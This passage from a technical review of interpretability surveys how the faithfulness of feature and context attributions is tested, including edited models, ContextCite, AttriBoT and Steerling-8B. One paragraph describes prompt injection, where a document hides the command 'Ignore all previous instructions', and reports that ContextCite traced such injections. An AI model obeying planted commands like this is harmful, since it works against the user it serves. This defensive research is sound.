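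### Models whose workings are known

Researchers can go further and construct the whole task or the model. Bastings and colleagues mention fully synthetic datasets and Hao's (2020) white-box networks, where researchers know the model uses certain features. Chan and colleagues suggest testing metrics on linear regression, where the correct explanation follows from the weights.

These tests remove the doubt about what the model uses, but Bastings and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to real data. Even complete knowledge of a model doesn't always determine one correct list of scores. The function min(x₁, x₂) is easy to understand, yet for inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out assign credit in three different ways, so a tester who calls one of them correct has again chosen a definition.

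### Whether explanations help people

Zhou and Shah favour evaluating explanations by their "demonstrable utility", meaning whether they make a measurable difference to a practical task, compared with no explanation or with an existing explainer. Their examples are finding false correlations during development, auditing a model's fairness before deployment, and helping people make decisions with the model. A search can't optimise this utility using only the model and the input, because it depends on what people do with the explanation.

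They add that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with any of these tasks, and they expect different explainers to suit different purposes. Studies with people also take longer than removal tests, and their results depend on the participants and how the explanation is displayed.

An explanation that helps people with a task isn't necessarily faithful either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed. A test of faithfulness therefore needs a task in which only accurate information about the model would help. Finding a planted shortcut is a good candidate, because people can succeed only if they learn what the model uses.

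### Testing the metrics with edited models

If faithfulness metrics are only indicators, they need to be tested too. Chan and colleagues estimated diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. To do this, they assumed that the explanations real explainers produce are more faithful than random scores.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited the model instead of relying on this assumption. They studied explanations that language models write in words, not feature attributions. They changed a model's knowledge in two ways, so that both versions gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, the edits could make Berlin the capital of France in one version and London in the other. Both versions would answer that Paris is not the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin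 would be faithful only to the first.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this design to fact checking, analogy completion, object counting and multi-step reasoning questions. In one counting question, the normal model counts two fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". An edited model that classes the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture also answers two. In the main experiments, they made the edits through the prompt and wrote the explanations to match them.

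They tested seven metrics, which work as follows:

- CC-SHAP compares the input words' SHAP scores for the answer with their scores for the explanation.
- Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a second system predict the answer.
- Counterfactual edits insert a word into the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word.
- Early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes damage the reasoning that precedes the answer. A larger change in the prediction counts as more faithful.
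- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, so a smaller change counts as more faithful.

The table gives diagnosticity as a percentage, first for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and then for Gemma 2 (9 billion). Random guessing would give 50%.

| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55.4 / 54.0 | 34.5 / 89.8 | 55.1 / 46.6 | 47.5 / 56.0 |
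| Simulatability | 1.3 / 7.7 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 2.0 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Early answering | 75.2 / 41.6 | 50.1 / 30.0 | 46.8 / 28.6 | 49.0 / 46.5 |
| Filler tokens | 82.4 / 28.0 | 55.4 / 55.1 | 43.2 / 26.6 | 51.5 / 47.0 |
| Adding mistakes | 49.3 / 40.5 | 58.0 / 59.9 | 57.9 / 41.7 | 44.0 / 55.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1 / 56.3 | 56.1 / 50.9 | 60.9 / 58.1 | 51.0 / 53.5 |
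| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 55.9 / 59.8 | 31.8 / 93.9 | 53.9 / 50.6 | 49.0 / 54.0 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no metric beats chance across all models and tasks. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. It scored above chance (50%) in all eight cases, though the difference was significant in only five. No metric did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. That task had only 200 examples, so even a score of 55% would be within the margin of error.

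Simulatability and counterfactual edits score near zero because ties count as failures, not because these metrics usually choose the wrong explanation. Both give yes-or-no or similarly coarse scores, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues' most-important-token metric had the same problem. When Zaman and Srivastava used changes in probability instead of yes-or-no results for the filler-token metric, its diagnosticity on facts rose from 0.8% to 82.4% for Qwen.

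The results also depend on whether the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation in each pair was more predictable to the edited model. The supposedly faithful explanation was nearly always more predictable for facts, but less than half the time for analogies, so the extreme CC-SHAP scores on the analogy task are hard to interpret.

The results on facts are therefore the best evidence against the metrics. Even on facts, the filler-token metric was right for 82.4% of the pairs with Qwen but only 28.0% with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metrics such as early answering may partly measure how sensitive a model is to incomplete, unfamiliar text, which is also a problem for removal tests. Results did not consistently improve with model size in tests of Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

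The study does not test comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but its design could be adapted to test them. A tester could train two classifiers on copies of a dataset with different planted words, then put both words into the same test text so that both classifiers give the same answer. An explanation that highlights the first classifier's word would be unfaithful to the second. Comprehensiveness should give it a lower score on the second classifier than on the first, and the tester could count how often this happens.

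## Do these methods work for large generative language models?

Most of the models in these tests are classifiers, which return one probability for a short input. A generative language model writes a response token by token, often from thousands of tokens of context, such as a set of retrieved documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for tracing a response back to the parts of the context that led the model to write it. These parts, called sources, can be words, sentences or whole documents, and a removal test removes them instead of features.

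A passage that led a model to write a statement may not support that statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the context supports the statement, but a faithful attribution should still point to the misread sentence. Developers who teach models to cite their sources usually want passages that support the claims, so those citations may not show which passages led the model to make the claims.

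### Choosing what to explain

The usual choice is the log-probability of the response R that the model has already written:

log p(R | C, Q) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here C is the context, Q is the user's query, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. The tester removes a source, keeps the response fixed and measures how much the sum falls. One forward pass computes every term in the sum, because the response is already known.

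The logarithm matters because the raw probability of a long response is tiny. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. No removal could lower it by more than that, so every ranking would have a comprehensiveness close to zero. On the log scale, halving the probability is a fall of 0.69, however small the probability was.

However, the sum reflects wording as well as content. Suppose that removing a passage would make a model write "The capital is Paris" instead of "Paris is the capital". The log-probability of the original response falls, although the answer is the same. Explaining one statement at a time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each response into sentences and measure the probability of one sentence, given the context, the query and the response up to that point.

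A tester can also use a task score, such as whether a newly written answer is correct. Harmless changes in wording don't affect this score, but the model has to write a new answer for every ablated context. The score also measures performance rather than reliance on the sources. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring sources and had Llama-3-8B answer again, its answers to two sets of questions improved. Part of that improvement may come from removing distracting text, so it is weak evidence of why the model gave its original answer.

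### The cost of a long context

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimates that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a context of 100 passages with 100 tokens each, leave-one-out over the passages takes 101 forward passes, which process about a million tokens and need 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Leave-one-out over the 10,000 tokens takes 10,001 forward passes, which process about 100 million tokens and need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Scoring passages therefore takes about a hundredth of the computation, but the scores can't show which words in a passage mattered.

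Most generative models also have no trained mask token, so the experiments in both papers delete the source instead. Deleting a sentence from a long document usually leaves readable text and may disturb a model less than deleting single words. But a later sentence may refer back to the missing one, and Basu and Chakraborty's tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters showed that choosing deletion or infill can reverse a verdict about faithfulness. Masked fine-tuning would get the model used to such removals, but it requires training the large model further.

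### Fitting a linear model to random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, needs fewer forward passes than there are sources:

1. Split the context into d sources.
2. Draw n random subsets of the sources, with every subset equally likely.
3. For each subset, delete all the other sources and compute the probability p of the original response.
4. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p must lie between 0 and 1.
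5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted values from which sources were present. Use LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
6. Take the weights as the attribution scores.

This method is similar to LIME but uses far fewer samples. In one example, 32 forward passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 99. LASSO can work with fewer measurements than sources if only a few sources matter. To check whether this condition holds, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sources whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and question answering, the number was usually small even when the context was long.

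They evaluated the scores in two ways. First, they measured how much the log-probability fell after removing the top one, three or five sources, which is comprehensiveness at a single cutoff. Second, they computed the linear datamodeling score, which resembles sensitivity-n but uses random subsets of any size and a rank correlation.

With 32 passes, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi. The linear datamodeling score favours ContextCite because it tests linear predictions on the same kind of random subsets that ContextCite fits. These subsets contain half the sources on average, so a good score shows that the weights predict what happens when about half the context is missing. A source's contribution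 may be different when everything else is present.

Leave-one-out and a linear fit score redundant sources differently. In the earlier example, either a or b is enough to add 0.40, and c always adds 0.05. Leave-one-out scores a and b at zero. An ordinary linear fit to the outputs for all eight subsets gives them 0.20 each, because each makes a difference only in the half of the subsets that lack the other. But if five sources each carry the information, a given copy matters only when the other four are missing, so its weight falls to 0.025, below that of c. Retrieved documents often repeat the same fact, so a low weight for each copy doesn't show that the model ignored the fact.

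ContextCite was tested on prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides a command such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in a document that the model will read. When an attack had changed the response, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. Like the tests with planted clues, this is good evidence that the method finds one dominant cause, but a response that depends on several weaker sources is harder to explain.

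### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues keep leave-one-out as the target and try to approximate it with less computation. Their simplest saving is to reuse internal values the model has already computed. In most generative models, the values for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so removing passage 60 leaves the values for passages 1 to 59 unchanged. Reusing them saves about half the computation on average and changes the scores only through rounding errors. In practice, it made leave-one-out 1.6 times as fast.

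Hierarchical attribution first removes whole groups of sources. With 100 passages in ten groups of ten, the tester removes each group in turn and keeps only the two with the largest effects. The tester then removes those 20 passages one at a time from the shortened context. This takes 32 forward passes, including one on the full context and one on the shortened context with nothing removed, and 20 of the passes process less than a fifth of the original text.

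The method assumes that removing a group has about the same effect as the sum of its members' separate effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia paragraphs, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The method can still fail when two groups contain the same fact. Removing either one alone has no effect, so the tester may discard both. If the tester discards only one, the remaining copy becomes essential in the shortened context, and its source gets a high score where exact leave-one-out would give zero.

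A third way to reduce computation is to run leave-one-out on a smaller model from the same family, called a proxy. The large model writes the response, and the proxy only computes how probable that response is with and without each source. On HotpotQA, the 70-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter proxy.

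These correlations are high, but the scores describe the proxy, so an auditor could miss a fault that only the large model has. Proxy pruning reduces this risk by using the small model to choose a shortlist of sources, which the tester then scores with the large one. When the 8-billion-parameter proxy kept ten sources, the shortlist contained 85% of the sources with unusually large effects on the large model, so the tester never scored the other 15% with the large model.

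The table shows how much computation each method needs for the context of 100 passages, as a share of what plain leave-one-out needs. This follows Liu and colleagues in assuming that computation grows in proportion to parameters and tokens.

| Method | Forward passes | Computation | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 100% | exact by definition |
| Caching | 101 | about 50% | same scores apart from rounding |
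| Hierarchical, keeping 2 of 10 groups | 32 | 13% | 0.97 correlation between group effects and summed scores |
| Proxy with 8 billion parameters | 101, small model | 11% | 0.94 correlation with the large model |
| Proxy with 1 billion parameters | 101, small model | 1.4% | 0.88 correlation with the large model |
| Pruning to 10 sources with the 8-billion proxy | 101 small, 11 large | 12% | 85% of the most influential sources kept |
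| ContextCite with 32 subsets | 32 | 16% | matched or beat leave-one-out in removal tests |

A tester can combine these savings. Liu and colleagues report combinations more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out, and say that explaining a response can then be 30 times as fast as generating it. They measured accuracy by how highly the approximations ranked the sources that most influenced the large model. Their combinations gave the best accuracy for a given running time on all three datasets, and matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation.

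That comparison has the opposite bias to the linear datamodeling score. It treats leave-one-out results as correct, and ContextCite doesn't try to reproduce them. Each paper's method does best on the measure closest to that paper's definition of importance, and neither measure shows which definition suits an auditor.

The approximate scores also agreed better with the sentences people had marked as important in HotpotQA than with the large model's own leave-one-out scores. This makes the explanations plausible. It may also mean that the approximations are better at finding text relevant to the question than at finding what distinguishes one model from another.

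### Finding combinations of sources

No linear score can express that either a or b is enough. An alternative is to describe the model's output as a sum of effects for single sources and for combinations. In the example, a and b each add 0.40, c adds 0.05, and the pair (a, b) adds −0.40, which prevents double counting. Adding the effects of whichever sources and pairs are present to the empty text's 0.50 reproduces all eight outputs exactly.

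A set of 100 passages contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so measuring each one is impractical for a large model. But if only a few combinations matter, a method can recover them from far fewer ablated inputs, much as LASSO recovers a few important sources.

*SPEX* (2025) looks for these combinations with a sparse Fourier transform, a technique for finding the few components that make up most of a signal. To reduce the number of model calls, *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the combinations from the trees. Both need many more calls than the 32 in ContextCite's example, so they make most sense when the tester has reason to suspect that the model combines several sources.

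### Training a generative model for the interventions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes a different approach, by training a generative model so that removals are familiar to it from the start. Its first condition for faithfulness, that scores predict the effects of interventions, limits the gap between the actual change in a token's raw output score, Δℓ, and the change that the attribution predicts, Δℓ̂:

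|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

The tolerance ξ is the largest acceptable error. An attribution is then faithful only for a stated kind of intervention and tolerance.

The second condition is that training includes the interventions. To meet it, Guide Labs built its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, as a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. During pretraining, each block of 64 tokens had its own masking rate, so nearly empty blocks appeared beside nearly intact ones. During later training on instructions, Guide Labs masked tokens in both the user's prompt and the response. An earlier diffusion model, LLaDA, had masks only in the response at this stage, so prompts with gaps would have been less like its training data.

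Masking too much text lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Guide Labs raised the typical masking rate from 20% to 80% during pretraining, and scores began to fall when the rate reached about 50%. In a later comparison on the same data, training on ten billion more tokens gave an MMLU accuracy of 41.6% with evenly spread masking rates and 28.0% with rates centred on 80%.

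Steerling also has a layer that divides its internal state into concepts just before the output. More than 33,000 of these have names, such as "gradient clipping", and training adds others without names. The raw score of each output token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. If a concept contributes 1.2 to a token's raw score, removing that contribution and holding the others fixed lowers the score by 1.2. The contributions therefore satisfy the first condition with no error, but only for changes made at this layer.

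After instruction training, the concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so people may be able to understand less than 89% of a prediction.

The clearest evidence for the second condition comes from steering, in which researchers add a concept's direction to the model's internal state to make the text express that concept. Pretraining had not included such changes, and when Guide Labs tried them on a late checkpoint, the text became less fluent and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The team then added four short training phases in which the model had to respond to injected concepts. The average rating for text quality was 1.14 out of 2 with these phases and 0.99 without them, and the rating for expressing the concept was 1.24 with them and 1.21 without.

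Training with the intervention therefore helped, mostly by keeping the text fluent, but it didn't make steering clearly better than describing the concept in the prompt. Steering had a combined rating of 1.15 after this training, while prompting had reached 1.16 with the earlier checkpoint.

The evidence for attributions to input tokens is weaker. The paper defines a token's importance as the effect of masking it, but computes the scores with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. In training, the model saw only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, never the blends in between, although the paper describes the whole path as made of states seen in training. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern concepts, so good results on them don't show that the token scores predict the effect of masking. A tester can avoid the problem by masking tokens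 directly, which takes one forward pass per token.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ from Steerling in data and architecture, so the comparison can't show how much the interpretability constraints reduce accuracy. Experiments on smaller models, with and without the concept layer, suggest that the reduction does not grow as models get larger.

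### Attributions to features inside the model

The same question arises for a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it most. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether attribution scores predict the effects of changing these features.

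The researchers used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from these features. SHAP and other explainers then scored each feature's importance to the classifier. The main test used the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear classifier and were active in at least 5% of the sentences. The researchers increased each feature in turn at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

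The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these effects. The "size" column ignores signs, and the "direction" column shows whether features with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful". An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests on that classifier.

| Classifier and score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
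| Linear, classifier weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network, input × gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

A rank correlation of 0.28 is modest, since one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. For the neural network, the explainers' correlations with each other were 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects, so agreement between explainers is poor evidence that any of them is right. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction across all the draws. But samples of 20 have little power to detect a weak correlation, and the average correlation for SHAP on the linear classifier was 0.264, almost the same as with all 116 features.

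Not all of the low values are evidence against SHAP. SHAP computes exact scores for a linear classifier, so calculation errors can't explain the 0.256. The scores describe a classifier trained on GPT-2's features, but the interventions change GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know which features influence the language model. A feature can help the classifier predict sentiment without having much influence on GPT-2's next word.

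The results for direction have a further problem, because the SHAP scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, each average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 training sentences. Both are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The correlation for direction would therefore be near zero even if every single-sentence score had the right sign. The plain weights keep their signs, which may be why they did much better.

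Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between a feature's score and the direction of the effect of removing it averaged 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are better than those for the averaged scores (−0.31 and −0.44), but still too weak for a researcher to determine reliably which way a feature pushes the model.

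Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP gave a higher score to a feature whose activation had changed than to another feature chosen at random 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion causes changes in many features, each too small to detect.

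These results support using attributions to choose candidate features to steer or remove, but not as a substitute for testing the intervention itself. Testing all 116 features directly takes only 117 runs per sentence, which is little compute for a model the size of GPT-2 Small. For a model with billions of parameters and millions of features, researchers have to work from a shortlist, and testing a random sample of the features left off it would show how much the attributions had missed.
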